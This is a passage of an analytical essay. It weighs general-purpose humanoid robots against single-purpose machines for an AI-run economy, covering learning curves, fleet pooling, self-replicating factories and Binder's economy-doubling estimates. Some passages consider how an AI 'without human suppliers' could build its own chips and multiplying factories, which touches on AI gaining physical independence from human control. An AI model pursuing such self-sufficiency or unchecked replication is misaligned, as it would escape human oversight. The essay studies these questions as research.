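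*Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, by the investment firm ARK Invest, gives a higher learning rate for industrial robots, roughly 50%. This can't hold for long, because each doubling of the number made would halve the average cost, and a million robots would cost no more in total than the first one. The firm also forecast sales of 3.4 million robots in 2025, but Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms that year.

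Machines get cheaper as more of them are built, whether they are general or single-purpose. Todd's main example of a 20% learning rate is solar power, and a solar panel has only one purpose. If an automated economy needed ten million identical pumps, the pumps would get cheaper with volume just as humanoids would. A general body's cost advantage is over machines that the economy needs in small numbers.

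Even there, building a small number of machines may lower their cost more than one would expect. Atouife and Jenkins studied electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types have about 24 gigawatts installed between them, of which the newer type accounts for only about 1. Halving the newer type's cost from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $60 billion of purchases if the two types share a learning curve, but about $3 billion if the newer type's cost falls only with its own production. This is because adding nine gigawatts to 1 is more than three doublings, while adding nine to 24 is less than half a doubling. A new single-purpose machine would similarly go through its first doublings quickly, and a simple one would start at a lower price than a humanoid. The ninefold gap is only right for machines whose first copies cost the same.

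Production volume might also matter less to a superintelligence than it does to us. The curve partly measures the effect of research, which *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* treats as a separate effect that grows with the research budget. Atouife and Jenkins mention evidence from the solar industry that firms paid for research out of sales, so a variant that few people bought would get little research. An AI that could think at very little expense could study a machine just as carefully whether it planned to build fifty copies or fifty million. But it could not get bulk discounts on materials, or justify an expensive automated production line, for fifty machines.

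### Shared parts

The comparison between a million copies and a thousand copies also leaves out that different machines share many parts, so factories don't have to learn to make each one entirely from scratch. Binder notes that a humanoid uses parts similar to those of a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. A warehouse cart or a taping head could use the same kinds of parts.

Suppose a general machine and a single-purpose one each cost $100,000 once factories have made a thousand of each. Production of the general machine then reaches a million, and its cost falls to about $10,800. Production of the single-purpose machine stays at a thousand, but $80,000 of its cost is for motors, bearings and chips that the general machine also uses. As suppliers make more of those parts, their cost falls to about $8,700, which brings the single-purpose machine down to about $28,700.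 That is less than three times the cost of the general machine, whereas with no shared parts it would be about nine times. If shared parts made up 95% of the original cost, the single-purpose machine would cost about $15,300, and working 50% faster than the general one would be enough to make up the difference. If they made up only half, it would cost about five times as much as the general one.

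This calculation still favors the general body too much, because suppliers already make many of its parts in enormous numbers. Denain and Rivière count about 7 billion cameras a year, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors, and tens of billions of bearings. A million humanoids would add less than 0.1% to the demand for cameras, a very small fraction of a doubling, so the cameras would hardly get any cheaper. A humanoid is largely a new arrangement of existing parts, so its price has less room to fall than if all its parts were new.

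The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025. Mass production of humanoids would give reducer makers a reason to expand, and reducer prices would presumably fall. But robot arms use reducers too, so the arms would also get cheaper. Many single-purpose machines need few moving joints, or none, and would avoid most of the expense.

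Some machines share few parts with anything else. The mirrors in the most advanced lithography machines have hardly any other use, and manufacturers make them in small numbers, so the machines would remain expensive. An AI that wanted new chips would have to pay for these machines whatever else it built.

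## When flexibility is worth its cost

The break-even volume is useful only to a firm that knows how much work is coming. When the work keeps changing, a general machine can be cheaper overall even if it is worse at each task than a machine built for it, because it can move to whatever needs doing next.

### Sharing machines between tasks

Suppose a site has 25 kinds of task. Each needs an average of 10 machines a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3, and demand for each task varies independently of the others. If demand follows a bell curve, a fleet two standard deviations above the average is large enough on about 98% of days. With single-purpose machines, each task then needs 10 + 2 × 3 = 16 machines, so the site needs 400.

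General machines can form one pool, with an average load of 25 × 10 = 250 machines. The standard deviation of the load grows more slowly than the average as tasks are added, because busy days for some tasks coincide with quiet days for others. For independent tasks it grows with the square root of their number, so the total has a standard deviation of √25 × 3 = 15, and the pool needs 250 + 2 × 15 = 280 machines.

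The site therefore needs 30% fewer general machines than single-purpose ones, so general machines would be cheaper overall even if each cost up to 43% more. If prices were equal, general machines working at 75% of the speed would still be cheaper, because the site would need 374 of them instead of 400 single-purpose machines. At half speed, it would need 560, which would cost more.

This comparison slightly understates the pool's value, because with 25 separate fleets at least one task would be short of machines on about 44% of days, whereas the pool would run short on about 2%.

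A site can also mix the two. It could give each task 10 single-purpose machines, enough for an average day, and keep some general machines for any work those machines can't handle. The table shows how many machines each arrangement needs, assuming every machine costs the same.

| Speed of a general machine compared with a single-purpose one | Single-purpose only | General only | 250 single-purpose, plus general ones for the excess |
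|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 280 | 298 |
| 75% | 400 | 374 | 314 |
| 50% | 400 | 560 | 345 |

The mixture is almost as good as a full pool when the general machines are fast, and much better when they are slow. The general machines do only about 12% of the work, so their slowness has little effect.

Pooling matters less as the site grows. Suppose each task consisted of a hundred independent jobs of the old size. It would need 1,000 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Separate fleets would total 26,500 machines and a pool 25,300, which is less than 5% fewer. A large automated economy could therefore get most of the benefit of pooling without general machines, as long as it could move its single-purpose machines to where the work was. It couldn't quickly move a furnace, or a haul truck from another continent. General machines should be most valuable at small or remote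 sites, and early on, when an AI had few machines of any kind.

### How much flexibility is enough

Car makers decide which plants will build which models one to three years before production starts. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, put the average gap between forecasts at that stage and actual sales at about 40%. They wanted to know how many models each plant should be able to build.

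In their simplest example, two plants can each build 100 cars, and demand for each of two models is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. If each plant builds one model, the firm sells 167 cars on average. If both plants can build both models, it sells 178. To sell that many without flexibility, the firm would have to add 15 cars of capacity to each plant. Flexibility therefore substitutes for spare capacity, and it has no value when the plants are so small that they are always full, or so large that they can meet any demand.

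They then simulated ten plants and ten models. Each plant could build 100 cars, and demand for each model averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 40. In the arrangement that did best for its cost, each plant built two models, and the pairs overlapped to form a closed chain. Plant 1 built models A and J, plant 2 built B and A, plant 3 built C and B, and so on to plant 10, which built J and I.

| Arrangement | Plant–model pairings | Average sales | Share of full flexibility's benefit |
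|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant builds one model | 10 | 853 | 0% |
| Five separate groups of two plants and two models | 20 | 896 | 43% |
| Chain with the last pairing missing | 19 | 929 | 75% |
| Closed chain | 20 | 950 | 96% |
| Every plant builds every model | 100 | 954 | 100% |

The chain works because plants can pass work along it. If model A sells unexpectedly well, plant 2 makes more of A and less of B, plant 3 makes the missing Bs, and the shift continues until it reaches a plant whose models are selling badly. The five separate groups have just as many pairings, but each plant can shift work only to its one partner.

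Jordan and Graves (1995, *Management Science*) also tested the idea on 16 real vehicles, using figures they had altered to protect company data. Adding six pairings to the existing plan gave 94% of the benefit of adding all 110 possible ones. They assumed that demand for similar cars rises and falls together to some extent, with a correlation of 0.3. If all 25 tasks in the pooling example had the same correlation, the pool would need 336 machines instead of 280. With perfect correlation it would need 400, so sharing would save nothing. *Adapting to Disruptions* (2023) finds similar diminishing returns in a model of goods moving through distributors, where extra flexibility eventually stops reducing shortages while goods pass through more intermediaries.

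The chain result suggests that a superintelligence may not need bodies that can do everything. Machines that can each do two jobs, with overlapping pairs, might do nearly as well. But the model leaves out the cost of switching between jobs, and each of its products can keep a plant busy. Many physical jobs, especially unplanned repairs, take an hour and then don't recur for months. A machine that could do only two such jobs would be idle nearly all the time, so the chain result is weak evidence about this kind of work.

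### Interchangeable tools and modular machines

Car makers have partly shifted to flexible machines. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) reports surveys of assembly plants around the world in 1989 and 1993–94. In the 43 plants that took part both times, the number of robots for each car produced per hour rose from 2.3 to 3.7, but machines' share of production steps barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Plants were mostly replacing fixed machinery with programmable robots.

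MacDuffie and Pil attribute the shift to the growing variety of models and to robots becoming better value. Changing a fixed machine required engineers and a lot of money, whereas a worker could often show a welding robot a new spot by moving its tip there. American plants kept far more fixed machines, and could do so because most built only one or two models. This roughly fits the cost model, but American firms also organised work differently, so product variety may not be the whole explanation.

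An arm with interchangeable tools can change jobs, but the tools have to be swapped and stored. *Automation, Digitalization, and Changes in Occupational Structures in the Automobile Industry* (Krzywdzinski, 2020) describes how Toyota's body lines of the 1990s lost time whenever workers changed the gripping tools, and needed a lot of space to store them. In the early 2000s Toyota introduced a single tool that reaches into the car body from above and holds the parts during welding. This was possible because the company had standardised the gripping points across models. One line could then build up to eight models, and Toyota estimated that it saved 50% on production equipment and 70% on the cost of introducing a new model. Much of the flexibility came from redesigning the cars, and an AI that controlled its own products could redesign them even more freely.

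Nissan instead used robots to hold the body parts as well as weld them. According to MacDuffie and Pil, the robots could change position at once to suit any Nissan model except trucks.

*Modular machines* are built from standard units that their owner can rearrange. The robot maker KUKA has proposed a body shop in which driverless carts move car parts between separate robot stations in whatever order each car needs. In 2020, Krzywdzinski described this as still far from practical use. Audi had a more modest version, in which carts carried sports car bodies and only some stopped at special stations, such as the one for fitting fabric roofs. A change of product might make a few modular units useless but not the whole line.

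Toyota's Takaoka plant uses a mixture much like the one in the pooling table, except that people provide the flexibility. The first assembly shop costs least to run at 200,000 cars a year. When demand exceeds that, a second shop takes the extra work. The second shop has no automated assembly steps, so Toyota can convert its stations very quickly.

Firms don't always buy as much flexibility as they can. MacDuffie and Pil found that Honda and Suzuki were good at choosing the cheapest robot for each task, often one with fewer joints. From the 1990s Daimler and Volkswagen limited each body line to one family of models, which Krzywdzinski describes as a trade-off for using more advanced technology.

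### What happened when Tesla automated too much

Machines have done most of the welding, pressing and painting in car plants for decades. Final assembly, where workers add seats, wiring, windows and hundreds of other parts, is much harder to automate because it has many different steps and variants. General Motors, Volkswagen and Fiat tried to automate it in the 1980s, but most of the industry later scaled back. MacDuffie and Pil saw equipment with failure rates as high as 30%, which forced some plants to work overtime or add a third shift.

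Tesla tried again with its Model 3, aiming to build 5,000 a week. The main assembly line, called GA3, depended on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars. The factory also had a complicated network of conveyor belts, which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "wasn't working" (Business Standard). One robot used a vision system to pick up fibreglass mats and fix them to the top of the battery pack. Musk called it "flufferbot" and said human hands were much better at picking up fluff (Fortune, 2018).

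In April 2018 Tesla made 2,270 Model 3s in its best week, less than half its target. Musk admitted that month that the company had automated too much, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*. Tesla (2018) told shareholders in its first-quarter update that it had added "too much automation too quickly" and had gone back to manual or partly automated work on parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of final assembly. Tesla also removed the conveyor network.

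Tesla said in its August update that downtime in the robotic lifters and the density of the line had also slowed GA3. To get round this, it quickly built a second line, GA4, with a layout similar to the one it used for older models. In the last week of June, Tesla built 5,031 Model 3s, about 20% of them on GA4. Quality and production costs were about the same on both lines, so GA3's hundreds of robotic lifters had not yet made the cars cheaper to assemble.

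The retreat covered a small part of the factory. Stamping, welding, painting and most battery and motor production stayed highly automated, and final assembly made up only about 3% of the car's cost, excluding components. Tesla said the manual work was temporary and that it still planned to automate those steps fully. It had reason to describe its mistakes this way to shareholders, and Krzywdzinski calls the attempt a grandiose failure. But Tesla did reach its weekly target, and says it averaged about 4,300 Model 3s a week in the third quarter.

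It is unclear how much of this would apply to a superintelligence. The mats were hard for a machine to see and grasp, and better control might solve that. Reliability is a separate problem, because a rigid line can stop when any one machine does. If a line has 100 machines that each work 99% of the time, and any one failure stops the rest, the whole line runs only about 37% of the time. Firms reduce the problem by keeping stocks of half-finished work between stations. General machines that could take over from whichever one had failed would also help, and a few could cover the whole line. Tesla's use of people for this kind of work shows that flexible labour is valuable on an unfinished production line, but not that the worker has to be human or look like one.

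### Would a superintelligence need less flexibility?

Car makers pay for flexibility partly because they can't predict what customers will buy. A superintelligence would probably forecast better, and if it ran the whole economy, it would be its own main customer and could decide how many pumps to build next year. It could also postpone routine jobs to even out the load. If this cut the standard deviation in the pooling example from 3 machines to 1, separate fleets would need 300 machines and a pool would need 260. Pooling would then save 13% of the machines instead of 30%, and a general machine that cost 20% more would no longer be worth buying.

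Even a perfect forecast doesn't remove variation in demand. Suppose the site knew a year ahead that it would need 16 welding machines on Tuesday and 7 on Wednesday. It would still need 16 machines, with 9 of them idle on Wednesday, unless it could reschedule some of the work. Jordan and Graves give a similar example, in which a firm has two plants that can each build 100 cars and knows that demand will be 90 for one model and 110 for the other. If each plant can build only one model, one has spare capacity while the firm turns away ten customers. An AI could build plants of exactly the right size, but it could not resize them every time demand changed.

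Faster technical change instead favors flexible machines, because a special machine has to earn back its cost before the job disappears. Suppose the factory in the bracket example makes 200,000 brackets a year. The original press has to make 475,000 to pay for itself, which takes about two years and five months. If AI makes the press cheaper to design, it has to make only 137,500, which takes about eight months. But the same AI might keep improving the product that uses the bracket. If a new design made the press useless every six months, the robot arm would be cheaper overall, even though the press now costs much less.

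The press could still be the better choice if AI shortened its payback time faster than it shortened the product's life. But even if design cost nothing, tooling and physical tests would keep the payback time at six months. An AI could also redesign the bracket less often. A car maker may have to scrap good equipment because a rival has brought out a better car, but a single AI in control of the economy could wait until the improvement was worth more than the press. Competing AIs might not be able to wait.

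Obsolescence would affect some kinds of work much more than others. Servers and robots might change every few months, and the machines that assemble them would have to change too. Ore still has to be mined however much chips improve, so a haul truck is unlikely to run out of work. Its owner might want to replace it with a better truck, but general machines face the same risk, since a better humanoid would make the old ones less valuable even if they could still do useful work.

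General machines can also be useful before the rest of a factory is ready. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared general-purpose arms with specialised mills in imagined factories that build things atom by atom. The mills were much faster, but a new mill could not be used until the other mills on its line were ready, while a new arm could start on whatever job came next. An AI that often rebuilt its factories would have many unfinished lines, so this difference could matter even if each line was very efficient once complete.

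The AI's need for general machines depends largely on how quickly it could build a special one after discovering that it needed it. Drexler's view that versatility would come from design offices and machine shops is strongest if that time is short. If an AI could design, build and install a machine in a week, it would need general machines only for jobs that couldn't wait a week. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and many more jobs can't wait that long.

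## Machines that build more machines

An AI that wanted far more machines than it started with would have to use its existing machines to build the rest. How fast their number could grow would depend on two properties of the whole collection. *Closure* is the degree to which a set of machines can make all its own parts, and *replication time* is how long the set takes to build a copy of itself. Neither property requires any one machine to be versatile. Groups of single-purpose machines and groups of general-purpose robots could both multiply, so the comparison depends on how fast each group could do so and which parts it would still have to get from elsewhere.

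### Why a set can copy itself when no member can

A workshop might have a furnace that casts metal, a milling machine that cuts the castings to size, a winder that makes electric motors, and an arm that fits parts together. None of these machines could copy itself. The furnace can't make a motor, for example, and the winder can't make a casting. But together they could build a second workshop if the furnace can cast the frames of all four machines, the milling machine can finish them, the winder can make every motor, and the arm can do the assembly. Closure requires only that every part of every machine can be made by some machine in the set.

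A real workshop would fail this test because it can't make the chips in its controllers. Adding a chip plant would fill that gap, but the workshop can't make the plant's lenses and pumps. Freitas and Merkle describe a method for closing such gaps from a 1980 NASA study of lunar factories. Engineers would compare everything the factory needed with everything it could produce, add machines to fill the gaps, and repeat the check on the new machines until no gaps remained. Freitas, who co-edited the study, described a version of the factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon.

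The factory also has to make each part fast enough. Suppose a workshop contains 10,000 screws and its one screw machine makes 20 a day. Copying the workshop would take at least 500 days, however fast the other machines were. With ten screw machines, each containing 100 screws, a copy would need 10,900 screws, but making them would take about 55 days. A designer of single-purpose machines has to get the proportions of the different machines right, whereas general-purpose machines can switch to making whichever part is holding up the copy.

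Full closure is certainly possible for a large enough set of machines. Freitas and Merkle offer the factories of the United States as proof, since together they can make more factories. The US imports some essential machines, including the most advanced lithography equipment, so the world's factories would be a safer example. Freitas and Merkle answer the objection that factories depend on human workers by arguing that a system that makes its whole structure is self-replicating even if people control it. That definition is reasonable, but a self-sufficient AI would still have to replace the workers' physical labor as well as their decisions.

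Small sets of machines usually reach only partial closure. Studies of manufacturing in space estimated that machines there could make 90 to 96% of what they needed from local material. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", by analogy with the vitamin C that people can't make. At 96% closure, each new factory would need 4% as much material from Earth as one shipped whole.

Microchips are the hardest parts for a self-replicating factory to make for itself. Freitas and Merkle estimate that chip-making equipment weighs about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips it contains, and that a machine making one chip a minute would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips. A lunar factory could import its chips because they weigh so little, but an AI without human suppliers would have to make its own, including the chips that run the minds controlling the new machines.

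### Von Neumann's universal constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how one machine could copy itself. His *universal constructor* is the extreme case of a general-purpose machine, because it can build any machine whose description it receives, provided it has the parts. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, the constructor needs a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit to coordinate them, and a tape of instructions.

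Von Neumann used the tape twice so that it would not have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on forever. The building unit first treats the tape as instructions and makes a new constructor. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new constructor gets the duplicate. Copying the tape is the same kind of task however complicated the machine is.

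In the physical version, which Freitas and Merkle call the kinematic model, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, identifies each, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together. Eight kinds of part might be enough, including girders, a "muscle" that contracts, and organs that weld and cut, but the machine might need hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts in total. Von Neumann died in 1957 without finishing the design. He had left the energy supply for later, and the machine had no way to repair itself. The only version he designed in detail was a pattern on a grid, which took up about 200,000 squares including its tape. Programmers first ran a simplified version on a computer in 1995.

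Von Neumann's proof shows that a general-purpose replicator is logically possible, but it assumes that somebody supplies the parts. He warned that choosing parts that were too large would make the problem disappear. Freitas and Merkle mention a LEGO robot that copied itself very quickly for its size, but it was comparatively simple, and they point out that replication also takes longer when a machine has to make its components from raw material. Humanoids that assembled more humanoids from boxes of motors and chips would be closer to the LEGO robot than to a self-sufficient economy. Most of the work of copying them would still happen in the factories that made the motors and chips.

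### Drexler's move from assemblers to factories

Eric Drexler's early work on *molecular nanotechnology*, which would build things by placing atoms or small molecules one at a time, began with a machine much like von Neumann's. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, the *assembler* he described in 1986 was a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, a tape reader behind it and conveyors to bring it molecules. Drexler estimated that the arm, its helpers and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours it would make 36 copies working alone, but if every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion.

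By 1992 Drexler had replaced the free-standing assembler with a factory. In the design that Freitas and Merkle describe, mills make blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across, each mill performing one fixed operation on the parts that pass it. Programmable arms then join the blocks into larger ones, over ten stages in all, to make an object of about a kilogram. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram and would take about an hour to make its own weight in products. If it could make all of its own components, it could copy itself in that time, though no single mill or arm could copy itself.

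The later design combines fast mills, which make huge numbers of identical blocks, with flexible arms, which put the blocks together in different ways. Drexler also allowed for some arms to work at the smallest scale, so the factory could make an unusual block without a mill designed for it.

Safety became part of the case for factories. People had worried about "grey goo", tiny machines that would escape and copy themselves without limit. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanoscale manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves, which would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. A factory could be fixed in place, depend on prepared materials, and have no way to mutate. Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, announced the paper in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) and compared a machine taken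 out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted governments to ban anything that resembled a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

This is a good argument that an accidental escape would be harmless, because an escaped mill could do only one job and would lack power, materials and the other mills. The design offers less protection against a controller that wants the factories to multiply, because a factory that makes all its own parts can still make another factory. Phoenix and Drexler themselves thought weapons were the greater concern.

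Nobody has built a molecular assembler or a factory of this kind, and the speeds given for these designs are calculated.

### Mills against arms, step by step

Freitas and Merkle compare specialised and general machines by imagining two molecular factories, each grown from a seed of 5 × 10¹¹ atoms. One consists of specialised mills and a few arms for final assembly, so few that Freitas and Merkle leave them out of the calculation. The other consists entirely of programmable arms. Each factory grows until it can place 10²⁰ atoms a second, enough for about half a cubic millimetre of diamond.

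The mill factory makes 100 types of part, each containing 10,000 atoms. Each type has its own line of 10,000 mills, and each mill adds about one atom to every part that passes it. Conveyors carry 500,000 parts a second past each mill, so the million mills together place about 5 × 10¹¹ atoms a second. Each mill contains 250,000 atoms, so the mills contain 2.5 × 10¹¹ in total, which Freitas and Merkle double to cover overhead. The factory therefore takes about one second to place as many atoms as it contains.

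Each arm contains 10 million atoms, so the other seed consists of 50,000 arms. An arm moves a million times a second and needs two movements to place an atom, so it places 500,000 atoms a second, the same as a mill. The whole seed places 2.5 × 10¹⁰ atoms a second and would take 20 seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. Freitas and Merkle double this to 40 seconds to allow for overhead.

The number of doublings a seed needs is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target output to its starting output. This is 27.6 for the mills and 31.9 for the arms.

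| | Mills | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in the seed | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Atoms in each machine | 250,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Atoms each machine places per second | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Atoms the whole seed places per second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time to copy the seed | 1 second | 40 seconds |
| Time to reach 10²⁰ atoms per second | 28 seconds | 1,276 seconds |

If one seed places atoms 20 times as fast as another of the same weight, it should copy itself in a twentieth of the time, but the table gives a fortieth. The discrepancy arises because Freitas and Merkle count overhead in two ways. For the mills, they count it as half the seed's weight, while for the arms, which make up the whole weight of their seed, they count it as extra time.

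If the arms also made up only half of their seed, there would be 25,000 of them. They would place atoms at a fortieth of the mills' rate, take 40 times as long to copy themselves, and reach the target in about 1,320 seconds. If the arms needed no supporting equipment, both differences would be 20-fold and they would reach the target in about 640 seconds. The mills are much faster in both cases, but how much faster depends on how much supporting equipment the arms are assumed to need.

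The mills' advantage comes entirely from weight. A mill and an arm place atoms equally fast, but the arm weighs 40 times as much, so a seed of a given weight contains far fewer arms than mills. There is no reason to expect the same ratio between a haul truck and a humanoid, but the growth of larger machines also depends on how much each machine produces relative to the resources needed to make it.

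Even at the molecular scale, the speed advantage of mills over arms is uncertain. Freitas and Merkle warn that it depends heavily on how fast the conveyors and arms move. Drexler's figures include replication times of about 3 seconds for mills and 5 seconds for arms. An AI might accept a difference that small to have machines it could reprogram.

New arms could also close some of the gap because they can start work before a whole line is ready. If every atom added to the arm factory immediately helped to place more atoms, the factory would double in about 28 seconds instead of 40. The difference would become large over many doublings, but a factory of mills that doubled every second would still be far ahead.

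The mill factory can barely vary its small parts, because each new kind of part needs a new line of mills, and engineers have to design and test each kind of mill separately. Arms bend more than mills and so make more errors, but Drexler thought it would be easier to design arms that could work around faults. Freitas and Merkle compare the mills to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess faster than a general-purpose computer of comparable size could, but could do far fewer other things. As with any specialized machine, the lost flexibility matters most when the products keep changing.

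### The Autofac

Larger systems generally take longer to replicate. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 living species and nine artificial systems, real and proposed, and found that replication time in living things rises with roughly the fourth root of weight, so a species 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. For machines made of ordinary materials, they expected months or years. The NASA lunar factory would have taken a year to copy its 100 tons, and they estimated a few months to a year for a machine shop. They doubted that such replicators would ever be worth the money, since an investor would have to pay skilled people to operate them remotely for 2 to 20 years while the factory grew. An AI that could operate the machines itself would remove the cost of those operators.

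Carl Feynman, an engineer, has proposed a machine shop of this kind, called the Autofac, that would copy itself much faster. It would be a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms and full of small robot arms and machine tools. An AI in a distant data centre would run it. Someone would feed in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac would build a second shed against its own wall and fill it with copies of its machines.

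Feynman starts from the time that a machinist would take to build another machine shop, which he estimates at about a year. One professional machinist agreed with him. He then shrinks everything to a fifth of normal size. A tool that moves at the same speed has a fifth of the distance to travel, so it finishes five times sooner. Working around the clock makes the shop four times as fast, and he assumes that the AI is only half as quick as a person:

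1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

In a comment on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Feynman says that making the machines smaller gave him his largest single gain. He acknowledges that ovens and electric motors don't shrink as well and that tiny products are of little use, so he would let the small machines multiply first and have them build larger ones at the end.

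The Autofac is also a mixed system. The arms load the tools and put things together, and separate machines draw wire, wind motors, roll sheet metal, make screws and grind ball bearings. Feynman included the special machines because they greatly reduce the labour, and omitting one would make the estimate too optimistic.

Critics objected most strongly to Feynman's treatment of the vitamin parts, the ones an Autofac can't make for itself. By weight, an Autofac is 92% steel and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, which leaves about a kilogram of chips, sensors, insulation and other materials. The billion Autofacs he imagines after three years would need about a million tonnes of these parts from outside, mostly items that are difficult to make. Weight is a poor measure of how close an Autofac comes to making all its own parts, because the last kilogram probably accounts for a large share of the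 work in the original supply chain.

Other objections concern the machining. Cutting tools wear out, and the tougher ones contain scarce metals. Feynman replied that a shop can soften worn steel tools, recut them and harden them again. One critic asked whether each generation of machines would be less precise than the one before, and Feynman answered that by about 1840 machinists knew how to make precise tools from cruder ones. Running without people is a harder problem. An engineer described a firm that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robotic cells could run alone for six hours or more, but some still needed frequent attention.

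Critics also doubted that a simplified economy could compete with the real one. Manufacturers use plastic casings and carbide tools because they are cheaper, and a machine shop that replaced them with steel would need more work to make the same product. This is a strong objection if the Autofac has to sell its products in a market. An AI that couldn't buy from anyone would have a different reason to simplify, since it would have one less supply chain to build for every material it removed, but its production would be slower. Feynman expects the project to take many years, so five weeks is a target for a mature design rather than a forecast.

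### How fast a whole economy could double

Estimates for whole economies avoid some of these difficulties because they include the steelworks and chip plants. For example, suppose an economy has $100 of machines and buildings, which produce $130 of goods a year. Production uses up $60 of materials and power, and $10 of new equipment replaces what wears out. The economy can add the remaining $60 to its $100 of capital, so it grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. If the new capital starts work immediately, the economy doubles in about 14 months.

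Binder does this for 398 industries at once in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using a method that von Neumann also devised. The industries have to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists what each industry produces. A lists the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings each industry needs. The growth rate is g, and Binder looks for the mix of industries that makes it largest.

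Binder assumes that AI can do every job, that nobody invents better production methods, and that the economy makes everything it uses. He starts with free labour, then adds the costs of replacing workers and other obstacles. The table gives the resulting doubling times for plants that run around the clock with realistic stoppages and for plants that never stop.

| Assumptions, added one at a time | With realistic stoppages | Without stoppages |
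|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 12 months | 7 months |
| Buildings take 6 months to become useful, equipment 1 month | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The last row rests on a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. Binder gives a simpler case elsewhere, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. He also repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries with less detailed tables. Leaving aside two that he considered unreliable, the doubling times ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 years. With solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs instead of fossil fuels, the economy with realistic stoppages would grow at 0.45 a year rather than 0.79, doubling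 in about 18 months.

The first two rows are the most informative for the choice of robot bodies. Binder assumes that humanoids do all the physical labour, which he considers conservative because other machines would usually be more efficient. Each humanoid costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it hardly ever stops. Making them takes only 1.4% of output. If their labour were free, the economy would double only about a month sooner, so in this model replacing them with perfect single-purpose machines could save at most that month, unless the machines also changed how the factories themselves worked.

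Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his own table it raises the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the cost of general-purpose bodies would no longer be negligible.

This calculation assumes closure, and Binder doesn't test that assumption. The US government's tables lump many products together, so a part that only one foreign factory makes isn't listed separately. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip production might be the main bottleneck, because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital and that an economy could build more plants to make up for the delay, but he conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger industry.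 Other readers asked who would buy all the output. Companies or governments that wanted more power might buy it.

Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates for Forethought. The first compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers added in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital they used. (The published note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate, manufacturing could replace its own capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from round-the-clock operation to outweigh labour costs, and better management by AI to speed up production two to four times, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

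For the second method, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoids as good as the best human workers. Each would do the work of six average labourers earning $40,000 a year, and so produce $240,000 of value a year. A $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about five months. But that price includes only a small charge for the factory that made the robot, and doubling the number of robots would also mean building more factories. To account for this, they raise the estimate to between one and two years, then reduce it to about a year because AI would do the design work cheaply. They trust this method less than the first. Elsewhere in the note they speak of "a few years", so they are not confident about the figure.

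The second estimate also explains why, in Binder's calculations, a $30,000 humanoid would pay for itself in six weeks while the economy takes about a year to double. The robot's owner can spend its earnings at factories that already exist, but doubling the whole economy also requires building more factories, mines and power stations, which make up nearly all of the capital. Making more humanoids quickly without expanding that other capital would soon use up the supply of parts.

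Both sets of estimates assume roughly present-day equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think that very small machines might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's central estimate is that the economy could double in four to eight months with existing technology if the machines no longer had to suit human workers and wages.

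Some of that gain comes from using less specialised equipment. American factories have replaced workers with machinery for seventy years, which raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital used to make each tonne of steel. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simpler equipment could then be a better investment than a modern one with five, because the economy could build it sooner and with fewer resources. Equipment that lasts thirty years is also wasteful in a rapidly growing economy, since almost all of its useful life would come after the economy had outgrown it.

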